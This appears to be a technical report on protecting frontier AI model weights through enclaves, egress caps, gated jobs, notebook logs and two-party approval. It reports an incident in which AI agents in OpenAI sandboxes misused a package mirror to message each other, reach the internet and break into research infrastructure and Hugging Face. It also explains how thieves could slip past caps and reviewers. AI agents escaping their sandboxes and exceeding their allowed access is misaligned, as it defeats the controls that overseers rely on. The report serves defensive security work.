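A weight enclave has to fit in one place, which conflicts with training across several data centres. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates at every step. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection, and transfers above the outgoing limit have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft suggests a daily exchange but describes the idea as speculative. If a step took ten seconds, each site would run 8,640 steps between exchanges. The draft says distributed training may prove infeasible under this rule and requests evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough.

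Confidential computing also becomes harder with more than one machine. NVIDIA's version covers up to eight GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid measured nothing larger. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough to run the earlier hypothetical model with 500 billion weights. Training that model would take seven terabytes for the weights and optimizer state alone, which requires at least five such servers. Between servers, confidential mode blocks the usual direct path from GPU memory to the network, so data takes a slower route through the processor. The overhead of a frontier training run may therefore exceed the 13% for training on one server.

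New chips could remove some of these limits, but not soon. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the main processor to isolate memory, whereas SL5 requires the AI chip to control this itself. Security features take years to develop, and manufacturers have to include them before they finalise a chip's design, so a company that hopes to switch to SL5 in six months must have persuaded its suppliers years earlier. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for connecting devices to remove the detour between servers, but their test machine did not yet support it.

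Debugging may be the most frequent difficulty for researchers. When a run fails, they normally open a session on the machine, print some intermediate values and try a fix. Inside a weight enclave, they have to add the print command to the code, get the new version tested and signed, and run it again. Hardware enclaves also switch off breakpoints, performance counters and the usual tools for finding slow GPU code, because these could expose protected data. The GPU's normal timers can give negative readings. A debug mode restores some of these functions, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the weights can be decrypted in debug mode, they can probably be decrypted outside the enclave too.

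Researchers can reproduce many failures on a small model in the wider network. For failures that occur only at full scale, a company could build diagnostics into the signed code, such as a report of which layer first produced an invalid number. Engineers would have to guess in advance which diagnostics they will need, and would still need another review to investigate an unexpected fault.

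## Restricted workstations and limits on outgoing data

Researchers do most of their work outside the weight enclave, on computers they also use for email, web browsing and company files. A restricted workstation is one of these computers with limits on its software, storage and connections. Even if it never holds the weights, an intruder who controls it can send requests in the researcher's name to the systems that do.

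### The researcher's computer

On a managed laptop, the researcher works on the machine itself, while the company decides which programs may run and checks the laptop's condition over the network. With a remote desktop, the files and programs stay on a server, and the laptop displays the server's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Someone who steals the laptop gets none of the files, but anyone using it can still photograph the screen.

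Anthropic relies on managed laptops. According to the company, by February 2026 only approved software could run on employees' devices, and only approved devices could sign in to systems containing weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts had to sign in again every hour. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so that stolen credentials don't work from an attacker's own computer.

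A stricter workstation also blocks USB drives and every website the company hasn't approved. Researchers then get software packages and papers from internal mirrors, which are servers where the company keeps copies of public collections.

| Restriction | Everyday task that becomes harder | Likely substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Software allowlist | Trying a new editor or debugging tool | A request to the security team |
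| No removable storage | Moving a large dataset between machines | An approved network transfer |
| Internet blocked by default | Looking up an error message, or using an online coding assistant | A list of permitted sites, or a second computer for browsing |
| Packages from a mirror | Installing yesterday's release, or code from another researcher's repository | A request to add it to the mirror |
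| Papers from a mirror | Following a reference to a blog post or dataset | A copy on request |
| No copying and pasting out of the remote desktop | Putting a graph into a talk, or an error message into a chat | A checked export |

These restrictions probably affect AI researchers more than most office workers, because AI research depends on very new public code. The code for a paper published last week may need a dozen packages in versions the mirror doesn't have, and one missing package can delay the whole experiment.

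The allowlist is probably less of a nuisance than it sounds, because most AI researchers write in Python, and an allowlist usually checks the Python interpreter but not the scripts it runs. This gap also limits the protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards for the company's strongest models at the time, says only that allowlisting and monitoring software on devices block less sophisticated malware.

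Incoming files need checks too. The draft SL5 standard requires them to be screened, so a researcher who needs a new dataset has to wait for a reviewer to check it as well as for the download. Even so, Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

### What is known about OpenAI's internet policy

In July 2025, several outlets reported that OpenAI had started blocking internet access by default. These reports don't corroborate each other, because they all retell one Financial Times article, which relied on several people close to the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

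The retellings also differ on how far the policy went. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a "deny-by-default" approach within internal systems, with parts of the infrastructure completely cut off from outside networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* says that internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says that nothing could reach an external network without approval. The difference matters to researchers because they would hardly notice a rule for the servers that hold weights, but a rule for their laptops would affect their work all day.

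OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the question. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that a spokesperson said the company was investing heavily in security and privacy, and that OpenAI denied it was responding to a specific breach. Maginative reports that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with and that OpenAI later refined them. But the complaint it quotes, that people "had everything or nothing", seems to be about access to secret projects rather than websites.

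Better evidence came a year later in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, where the company's models carry out training and test tasks. OpenAI had switched off internet access in many of them but still let models install software through an internal package mirror, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages.

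From May 2026, AI agents in these sandboxes misused the mirror to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, but by July 8 the agents had found another way out. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. An internal team had seen some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the outage didn't know how significant it was.

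This account confirms that OpenAI blocked the internet on some research systems, though these were sandboxes for models, not employees' computers. It also shows that a default block depends on the security of every service allowed through it. A mirror with no outside connection, stocked by staff with reviewed packages, would have closed this route, but new software would have taken longer to arrive. Limiting the amount of outgoing data would have made little difference, because messages and web requests are tiny compared with model weights.

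OpenAI says it is creating more isolated sandboxes and further restricting access to the internet and to weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists slower training cycles among the changes. It also reports that OpenAI stops a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert was false.

### Why a model's size helps the defender

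A thief can send a stolen password or a source file in a moment, but a frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more. Greenblatt (2024), an AI safety researcher, proposed using this difference in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If a company caps the data that can leave its servers, an intruder can't send the weights out over the network faster than the cap allows, even after taking over every server behind it. The shortest possible time for the theft is

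*time = size ÷ permitted rate*.

Sending one terabyte takes about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

A slower theft gives the company more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days goes unnoticed with probability *(1 − p)ᵀ*. The table uses an invented value of 5% for *p*. Its last two columns assume the thief first compresses the terabyte to 72 gigabytes, matching the compression ratio Brown and colleagues reached with a small model.

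| Permitted rate | Time for 1 TB | Chance of going unnoticed | Time for 72 GB | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 1.2 days | 94% | 2 hours | Over 99% |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 55% | 20 hours | 96% |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 0.3% | 8.3 days | 65% |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | Almost zero | 83 days | 1.4% |

Fourteenfold compression therefore more than offsets a tenfold tighter cap. If hundredfold compression worked, a 116-day transfer would take 28 hours, but there is little evidence that a model compressed that much would be usable.

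The daily chance of detection would depend on how much of the cap a thief uses, because using all of it is easier to spot. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, note that an attacker must choose between speed and stealth. If ordinary work uses 60 of the permitted 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who doesn't want to disturb it can use only the other 40, and sending the uncompressed terabyte takes 289 days. A cap close to normal use is therefore safer than a much higher one, but researchers will hit it on busy days. At the very least, the theft has to take longer than the company needs to notice it and cut the connection.

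### Limits per user and limits for the whole boundary

A separate limit for each account seems fairer because one person's large download can't slow everyone else down, but the total that may leave then grows with the number of accounts. At one gigabyte per account per day, a thief needs 1,000 days to take a terabyte through one account but only two days through 500, or about three and a half hours if the data is compressed fourteenfold. Someone who breaks into the system that manages accounts may control all of them at once. A company that gives its AI agents their own accounts may also have many more accounts than employees.

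A cap on total data leaving the boundary sets the same minimum time for stealing the weights however many accounts the thief controls, provided that the cap covers every site with a copy. If a company has weight enclaves at five sites and allows 100 kilobytes per second out of each, an intruder who has reached all five can take a different fifth of the model from each and finish in 23 days instead of 116.

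The two kinds of limit work well together. The boundary limit caps the total that could leak, and quotas divide that total among individual researchers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining rate limits with quotas and fixed formats for outgoing data. It also suggests that a server send messages only in reply to requests, so that a malicious program on the server couldn't start sending data without outside help.

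### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 cap

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block traffic if its volume looks suspicious. Anthropic said the limits would eventually be low enough to make stealing the weights before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. The controls were part of a set of more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic described them as more unusual and experimental than many of the others, which it considered established good practice.

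Before Anthropic could limit outgoing data, it had to find out which data was leaving its systems and by what route. Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks in general, presumably because unusual traffic is easier to recognise once the normal traffic is known. It also saw the controls as preparation for a time when it might have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

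In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the controls made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights more time-consuming and easier to detect, a more modest claim than its 2025 goal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again lists them among ten notable controls. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. Anthropic has not published the permitted rate of outgoing data, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. By October, Anthropic was testing prototype environments for air-gapped work and planned to isolate some inference systems soon.

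In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data at the edge of each weight enclave, to limit theft even if monitoring fails. An intruder with an administrator's account might raise a limit set in software, but can't make a slow physical link carry more data. The draft also calls for monitoring, including checks for data hidden inside ordinary-looking traffic.

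The draft lets each company set the rate, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. To stop a thief from taking 72 gigabytes in less than a year, a company would have to limit outgoing data to roughly 2.3 kilobytes per second, or 200 megabytes a day. That is enough for about 50 million tokens of English text, which an organisation running thousands of AI agents could easily exceed. The draft assumes attackers who can spend years on an operation, though a model may lose much of its value to them in that time.

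### When useful output is as large as the weights

A cap on outgoing data works only if the company needs to send out much less than a thief does. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that other controls are necessary where it doesn't hold.

In 2024 Greenblatt thought a limit on outgoing data might work even for a model with a huge number of users. His example was a future GPT-6 writing a book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, the books would take up ten terabytes, a tenth of the 100 terabytes he projected for the model. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger got below one bit per token with weak models, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and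 a 60% chance of being useful without such a guarantee. He later found it less compelling because developers had turned to smaller models, although this was partly offset because a company doesn't have to send users the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Rinberg and colleagues give a less favourable estimate. They guess that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte. If so, a cap that allowed normal service would delay a thief by about one day. A reader of their post suggested one to ten terabytes for both figures, counting each data centre's text separately, and this was largely accepted in the reply.

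Research systems don't have to carry customers' traffic, but this makes the assumption only somewhat safer. The same post estimates, from the usage of about 20 people working on AI safety, that such a team receives 0.7 gigabytes a day from models and agents. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would receive about 35 gigabytes a day. If outgoing data were capped at that amount, a thief could take a terabyte in four weeks, or a compressed copy in two days. The estimate is informal, and heavier use of agents would raise it. Some experiments, such as training a sparse autoencoder on activations many times the size of the model, need far more.

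If a remote desktop runs inside the enclave, its screen image counts as outgoing data. At two megabits per second, one person's screen uses 250 kilobytes per second, more than twice a cap of 100 kilobytes per second. A company with a cap that strict would have to run remote desktops in the wider network and let them exchange only small requests and results with the enclave.

The simplest remedy is to reduce the results before they leave the server. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining them, extracting only the necessary information, or removing the model's reasoning from its answers. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 10,000 questions and it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each. The complete record takes up about 200 megabytes, the whole daily allowance under the one-year cap calculated above. The scores alone would fit into 10 kilobytes, and 100 sample transcripts would add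 two megabytes. That is enough for a routine test, but someone studying how models reason would lose more, because the server might discard an unusual transcript they would have wanted to read.

Moving the next stage of the work into the enclave avoids the problem, since data that stays inside doesn't count toward the cap. A program there could search all 10,000 transcripts and return only the strange ones. But the company would have to approve that program first, and the researcher couldn't adjust it in a live session. When a researcher needs to export a large file, the company can make an exception and have a person approve it.

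Text also compresses well. If both ends of a connection run the same small language model, the sender only has to send what the model fails to predict. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real conversations with chatbots. A general 7-billion-weight model reduced the text to 18% of its size, and versions adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9%. By their estimate, this would extend the one-day delay to about ten days, but the estimate doesn't account for the thief compressing the weights. If 90 gigabytes of compressed text were allowed out each day, a thief could take a compressed 72-gigabyte copy of the weights in about 19 hours.

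A more drastic method transmits only yes-or-no answers. A weak model outside the boundary attempts a problem, asks a strong model inside ten questions, and revises its solution using the answers, so only ten bits leave the boundary. This fixed 23–72% of the weak model's failures on easier problem sets and 7–38% on harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't reliable enough for use. Their paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), describes a possible setup with several layers of models and the strictest limits around the most capable.

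None of these remedies protects small files. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, under a cap of one gigabyte per day, an attacker could send out a 100-megabyte LoRA adapter in 2.4 hours and a training recipe of a few kilobytes in less than a second.

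## Submitted jobs and audited notebooks

An egress limit does not stop small secrets from leaving, so a company also has to check what outgoing files contain. With a gated job, a researcher writes code against a stand-in for the protected model, submits it to run on the real one, and gets the results only after a check. With an audited notebook, the researcher works in a live coding session in the same environment as the weights, while a recorder saves every command and output for review.

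Checks on a gated job can prevent a theft because they happen before anything leaves the environment, whereas a notebook's log can only reveal a theft afterward, unless another control slows the thief down enough for someone to notice in time to stop it.

| Event | Gated job | Audited notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Code copies the weights into its output | A size limit or a reviewer stops the output | The log shows the copying, but only an egress limit can stop it |
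| Someone hides a small secret in ordinary-looking numbers | Reviewers may miss it | Reviewers may find it after it has left |
| A researcher prints something sensitive by mistake | Checkers hold the file back | The researcher has already seen it, and the log shows what to clean up |
| An intruder takes over an account | The intruder can submit jobs and wait for results | The intruder has a live session until someone notices |

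AI companies have published very little about using either arrangement. Health researchers have used both for years in trusted research environments, which are secure systems for analysing confidential records without taking copies away.

### How OpenSAFELY runs a job

In most trusted research environments, researchers open the data on a remote desktop. OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute developed during the COVID-19 pandemic, never shows them individual records. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, explain that it covers the family doctors' records of more than 99% of England's population, inside the data centres of the companies that already hold them. The Bennett Institute (2025) describes the path of a job:

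1. The researcher writes code to select patients and analyse their records. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data for testing it, with the same structure as the real data but random contents.
2. Once the code works, the researcher uploads it to GitHub, a code-sharing website, and submits it.
3. The platform runs the code automatically on the real records. Researchers can never open the intermediate files that describe individual patients.
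4. The researcher views summary tables, graphs and error messages inside the secure environment, using a tool called Airlock. It blocks very large files and certain file types.
5. To take a result out, the researcher explains what each file shows. Two trained checkers independently approve it, ask for changes or reject it.
6. The approved files leave the secure environment.

A person checks results after the run, and only those the researcher wants to take out. Someone working alone can therefore run code, look at the result and try again without waiting for a checker. Collaborators without access have to wait, because OpenSAFELY's rules in *Requesting release of research outputs* forbid users from describing unreleased results to them or letting them look over a user's shoulder.

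OpenSAFELY's *Logs*, which anyone can read online, list the project, user, start time and number of completed steps for each request. On 8 June 2026, for example, a request from a study of winter pressures on family doctors failed with 8 of its 12 steps complete. Another request from the same workspace, started about six hours later, completed all 16 steps.

By mid-June, OpenSAFELY's job request numbers had passed 26,300. OpenSAFELY (2026) counted over 200 projects from 30 organisations that spring, which suggests roughly 130 job requests per project, although the total includes maintenance jobs. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports a median of two requests per project to release results. These figures cover different periods, but researchers clearly run code far more often than they need a person to check their results.

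### Waiting times, rejections and complaints

Between July 2021 and October 2022, OpenSAFELY's checkers received 447 release requests. They answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. Of the 75 requests on which they timed their work, about 55% took less than ten minutes and 95% took less than half an hour. Most of the wait was therefore time in a queue, which more checkers could shorten. These figures measure the time to a first answer, and a researcher who has to change a file must submit it again.

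Delays were longer at a larger service, the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). It supports more than 800 projects, and two people check every output, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. In November 2023, ONS asked researchers in its *Service updates* to allow at least ten working days for clearance and said the recent average was closer to 15. In June 2024, the service replaced its three levels of clearance with one to speed up releases, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024).

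Rejection rates are harder to find. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* breaks rejections down by cause but doesn't give the share of requests that fail. Unrounded counts cause about 30% of rejections, missing explanations 25% and badly hidden small counts 20%. Missing underlying data and unsupported file types cause about 10% each. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) notes that data services are difficult to compare because they have not agreed on which measurements to collect.

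Evidence about users' complaints is also thin. Nab and colleagues concede that working without seeing the data may make problems harder and slower to solve. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* describes a stricter arrangement, in which researchers had to do all their analysis in a monitored room in Edinburgh. They used it over 442 days and listed several problems that lengthened their projects.

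*An Investigation of Factors Influencing the Postponement of the Use* (Rho and Park, 2023) reports a survey of 131 people in South Korean hospitals and universities about networks that analyse medical data without moving it. People who expected such a network to mean more work, or doubted it would be useful, were more likely to put off using one. Worries about privacy made no significant difference. Only 15 respondents had used such a network, so the survey mostly measures expectations. Those 15 were less inclined to postpone, perhaps because experience had reassured them or because the keenest researchers had tried it first.

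### What software can check

About half of OpenSAFELY's rejections involve counts that a researcher should have rounded or hidden, and a program can look for these. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO, a tool that does this while the researcher works. The researcher adds a short prefix to a familiar command, and SACRO produces the usual table and a verdict of pass, fail or review. A pass means only that the table has met a minimum standard, and a human checker still makes the final decision.

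Preen and colleagues argue against leaving decisions about which results to release to fixed rules. A zero in a table can reveal that nobody in a district earns above a certain amount, but it reveals nothing if the table counts cancers of an organ among people born without that organ. DataSHIELD, another system for analysing health data, does rely on rules. It gives researchers a restricted set of commands and releases results without a human check, much like a mediated API.

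SACRO can't detect a leak that arises from combining outputs. If one table gives the total income of 20 people and another gives the total for 19 of them, anyone can subtract to find the income of the twentieth.

In Smith, Albashir and colleagues' *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, a Scottish health-data service reports that the tool was as accurate as a human checker on past projects, but the case study gives no error rates. Elizabeth Green, who works on SACRO, writes that in wider use it failed on some users' older software and did not recognise a common command that combined two operations. Users had to update their software or split the command in two.

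### Gated jobs for AI models

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed using the health-data approach to let outside researchers study a model's internals. They would submit code and receive results without getting the weights. He also suggested offering them checkpoints from earlier in training.

OpenMined tried the same pattern with the video platform Dailymotion in 2023, as Beers and Toner describe. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. It reviewed their proposal and code before letting the code run. The researchers found that the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The trial protected a dataset rather than a model, but a company could follow the same steps with weights.

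An AI researcher would have better stand-ins than OpenSAFELY's users have, because a small open-weight model is a working language model. OpenSAFELY's dummy patients have no realistic relationships between, say, age and illness. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* warns that their medical codes can be random too, so later steps that search for a particular code find nothing.

| Stand-in | What it helps to test | What it can miss |
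|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | Ordinary coding errors, and whether a method works at all | Behaviour that appears only in stronger models, and faults at full scale |
| Early checkpoint of the protected model | Code that depends on the model's own structure | Behaviour learned later in training |
| Full-size model with random weights | Memory shortages and errors in dividing the model among machines | Anything that depends on what the model has learned |

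The early checkpoint is suitable only if it is weak enough not to need protection. The random model has no learned weights to steal, but it reveals the architecture and takes as much computing power to run as the real one. A company might use the random model only for a short test run before an expensive job.

None of these stand-ins reproduces every failure. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run lasting weeks. Such a fault will rarely occur during a brief test on a few chips. When the full job stops, the researcher has to work out from its error messages whether the code or the hardware was responsible.

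A company could let software approve routine jobs. If a researcher runs an approved evaluation script with new settings, a program can check that the script hasn't changed, that the settings are within the allowed range, and that the result is a short list of scores. A person would review new code that reads weights or activations, or that returns an unfamiliar type of file.

The share of jobs that software can approve largely determines the cost. Suppose 1,000 researchers each submit ten jobs a day, and each job takes two reviewers ten minutes each. Reviewing all 10,000 jobs would take 417 staff working eight-hour days. If software approved 95% of them, 21 staff could handle the rest. The 95% is an assumption, and the rate would probably be much lower for research on new methods than for standard evaluations.

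### Where patient records and weights differ

The error logs that researchers use for debugging pose less risk to model weights than to patient records, because one line of text can expose a patient, whereas a useful copy of a frontier model takes up many gigabytes. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* bans commands that print patient records into error logs and limits users to the last 10 kilobytes of each log. If each of the 26,300 requests had returned 10 kilobytes of weights, the total would have been 263 megabytes, less than half a percent of the compressed 72-gigabyte model in the earlier example. An AI company can therefore let researchers see short error messages with little risk to the weights, though the messages could still reveal a secret method.

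Weights are also easier to disguise than health data. A health-data checker can look for a count of three patients, but stolen weights can look like the later digits of ordinary measurements. A table of 1,000 numbers with 15 digits each can hide about 6.2 kilobytes of data. Rounding to three digits cuts this to about 1.2 kilobytes. Checkers should therefore require rounding even when a table looks harmless. Because rounded tables can still carry some hidden data, the total output from all jobs also needs a limit.

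Health-data services mainly guard against honest mistakes. Green and colleagues conclude that researchers are too error-prone to be the main protection, and some services check only random samples of outputs or limit their volume. Those measures may be reasonable for trained researchers who don't want to expose anyone, but they are much less suitable against a spy, who can keep submitting small files until enough get through unchecked. A spy might also try to break out of the confined environment while a job is running, so a company has more reason than OpenSAFELY to review code before it runs.

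Public code is another part of the health-data model that AI companies can't easily copy. OpenSAFELY users may keep their code private while they develop an analysis, but must publish it with their results, or within 12 months of running it on real data. The code contains no patient data because researchers write it outside the secure environment. An AI company's research code contains the company's methods, so the company would need to restrict access to the log of that code.

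### What a notebook log should contain

Interactive sessions are common in trusted research environments. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes one that offers Jupyter notebooks and has the data's owner check outputs by hand. *Multiple modes of data sharing can facilitate secondary use* describes platforms that log queries to hold users accountable. Neither source measures how often such logs reveal misuse.

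An ordinary saved notebook is a poor audit log. A researcher can run its blocks of code in any order, change one and run it again, and the file keeps only the latest version. A useful log would record each command as it ran and the information in the table.

| Information | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Account, time, and whether a person or an AI agent gave the command | To find out who was responsible |
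| Complete code, including any files it loaded | A one-line command can start thousands of lines of code stored elsewhere |
| Exact checkpoint, dataset, software versions and random seeds | To repeat the experiment |
| Outputs, or the size and hash of very large ones | To establish what the researcher received |
| Weights read, files written and network connections opened | To notice copying that the code disguises |

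The recorder must run outside the session, because code that can read the weights may also be able to switch off a recorder in the same program or send it false entries. To protect the log, a company could follow OpenSAFELY, which keeps the full version of each error log in secure storage and lets support staff provide access to it in exceptional cases.

Guo and Tomlinson argue that occasional audits don't suit AI data centres, where models and data change constantly. They call for automatic, real-time logging that runs wherever systems handle data and doesn't slow the computing. They warn that the size and speed of these data centres make this very difficult.

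### Who reads the log

If copying the weights would take 20 hours under an egress limit, a weekly log review will come too late to stop it. Security staff are the obvious reviewers, but they may not know whether an unusual-looking command is normal for the experiment. A colleague from the same field could judge this better, but would have less time for their own research.

The volume of commands and output quickly becomes too large for people to review. If 1,000 researchers each run 200 commands a day, and each command and its output take up 250 tokens, they produce 50 million tokens a day. Reading all of it would take about 310 people working full time. An AI reviewer could read it for $250 a day at half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate for running a model. Agents would add to the volume.

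People would still have to investigate the alerts. If the AI reviewer wrongly flagged one command in a thousand, it would raise 200 false alarms a day. Checking these at ten minutes each would occupy about four staff. The reviewer could also miss a theft spread over several sessions, or follow instructions an attacker had hidden in a code comment. A company would need to test it regularly with staged thefts, because few alerts could mean either that nothing was wrong or that the reviewer was missing thefts.

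A cheap AI reviewer could also read each notebook command before it ran and hold suspicious ones until a person had looked at them. Five-second checks would add about 17 minutes to a day of 200 commands. The notebook would then work like a series of very small gated jobs, but the draft SL5 standard's ban on interactive coding would still keep it out of weight enclaves.

### Logs and reproducibility

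Researchers can benefit from the same records. Nab and colleagues checked the 59 completed papers that had used OpenSAFELY and found that all 59 had shared their code. They cite a review that found code sharing in less than 0.5% of medical and health research. OpenSAFELY also records the order of the steps in an analysis and keeps old software versions available, so others can rerun the code.

Sharing code doesn't ensure that it runs. Nab and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 research projects in which 74% of files in the statistics language R failed to run, and 56% still failed after the investigators fixed common problems such as missing software. Mandatory logging doesn't make researchers test their code. The Bennett Institute's *Understanding ehrQL feature usage in OpenSAFELY for health research* (2025) counted the features used in OpenSAFELY projects, found only 17 uses of the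 built-in testing feature, and concluded that few researchers were running tests.

OpenSAFELY's main database changes every week as patients move and doctors correct old records, so researchers can't repeat an analysis on exactly the same data. They can repeat an AI experiment much more closely because a saved checkpoint doesn't change, provided the log identifies the checkpoint and records the code, software and settings. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic may remain.

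A complete log also records attempts that a published paper leaves out. Nab and colleagues argue that OpenSAFELY's public record discourages researchers from trying many hypotheses on the same data and reporting only the one that worked. An AI company's log could likewise show whether a promising result came from the first training run or the best of 30.

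## Approval by two people for access to or export of weights

Interfaces, gated jobs and notebooks reduce the number of people who need direct access to the weights, but the engineers who build and repair those systems still need it. Under two-party approval, each engineer needs a colleague's approval first, so one dishonest employee or one stolen account isn't enough to reach the weights.

### How a request works at Anthropic

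Anthropic described its system in May 2025, when it first put a model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models. An employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee signs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves who they are. A stolen password alone won't get an attacker past this step.
2. The employee gives a justification for the request.
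3. A second person authorises it at the time of the request, which rules out approvals collected in advance.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

The time limit matters because employees forget to give up access they no longer need. If an engineer works with the weights for four hours a week and each permission expires after four hours, their account can access the weights about 2% of the time. A thief who takes over the account at any other time has to wait for the engineer's next approval or request one. Anthropic adds that the system makes attacks easier to detect, since security staff have less to monitor.

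Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that a second employee must approve access to weights and "other sensitive resources", and withholds further detail for safety reasons. Anthropic has not said publicly how long a permission lasts, who may approve it, or whether the approver sees the code that will run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists the control, but six of the listed controls have undisclosed caveats, and this may be one of them.

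### OpenAI's system and the SL5 draft

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) had described a similar arrangement, in which a service called AccessManager sent each request to the approvers that company policy named for that resource. Access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one person and expired after a set period unless renewed. GPT-4 suggested narrow roles so that someone who needed one storage folder wouldn't request access to all of them, and people checked its suggestions.

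That description dates from June 2024, and OpenAI's later publications give less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, alongside encryption and detailed logging, but doesn't explain how it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes after the Hugging Face incident, including a reduction in standing privileges, which are permissions that accounts hold all the time. It doesn't mention multi-party approval, but it gives only examples of the new requirements, so the omission is weak evidence that the approval process changed.

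The draft SL5 standard is stricter about who the second person may be. Thiergart and colleagues sort all jobs into five sensitivity levels, and at least one person from the top level, a "custodian", must take part in every operation on protected weights. Everyone fills in a long background disclosure modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. Custodians repeat the screening every 13 months, compared with every 18 months at the lowest level, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

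Custodians also control the buildings. Only they may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A technician replacing a faulty chip needs a custodian beside them throughout the visit.

Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because a private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft also includes NIST's advice to consider rotating who gives approval, which makes collusion harder. The two ideas conflict to some extent, because a company with four custodians can't rotate them much and a spy would know which four people to approach.

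### What the second person approves

"Access to weights" can mean several things, and a company that treats them all as one permission will approve more than it intends.

| Permission | Example | What the approver should check |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Running a repair script on a machine that can read the weights | The script, and whether an interface would be enough |
| Copy | Putting a checkpoint on a second cluster inside the protected network | How well the new location is protected, and when the copy will be deleted |
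| Export | Sending weights to a cloud provider or another site | The recipient, the encryption and who holds the key |
| Change the guarding code | Editing access rules, egress limits or logging | The exact change, and whether it opens a way around the other approvals |

On an ordinary machine, anyone who can read a file can also copy it, so letting people read weights without copying them takes further controls. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' tools to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Even an employee with an approved request can't simply send a checkpoint to a private storage account, although this doesn't prevent copying inside the perimeter.

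Export should require separate approval because the company loses some control over the copy. The weights of a commercial model routinely go to data centres that other companies own. Anthropic requires such partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people and approval for access. In the SL5 draft, the encrypted disks that carry large transfers between weight enclaves are exports too. A company could have one pair of employees approve the disk and a different pair release the key, so that neither pair could take a usable copy.

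Permission to change the code that protects the weights can be the most dangerous, since a single edit may cancel all the other approvals. In 2024 OpenAI required multi-party approval before anyone merged code into the version that controls its research infrastructure. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security software. Every change must have a cryptographic signature, and a designated team is responsible for the critical parts. Anthropic's model Claude helps review routine changes, especially small updates to code that people have already approved. Anthropic says these measures don't significantly slow its engineers, but gives no figures.

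### Enforcement by software and by split keys

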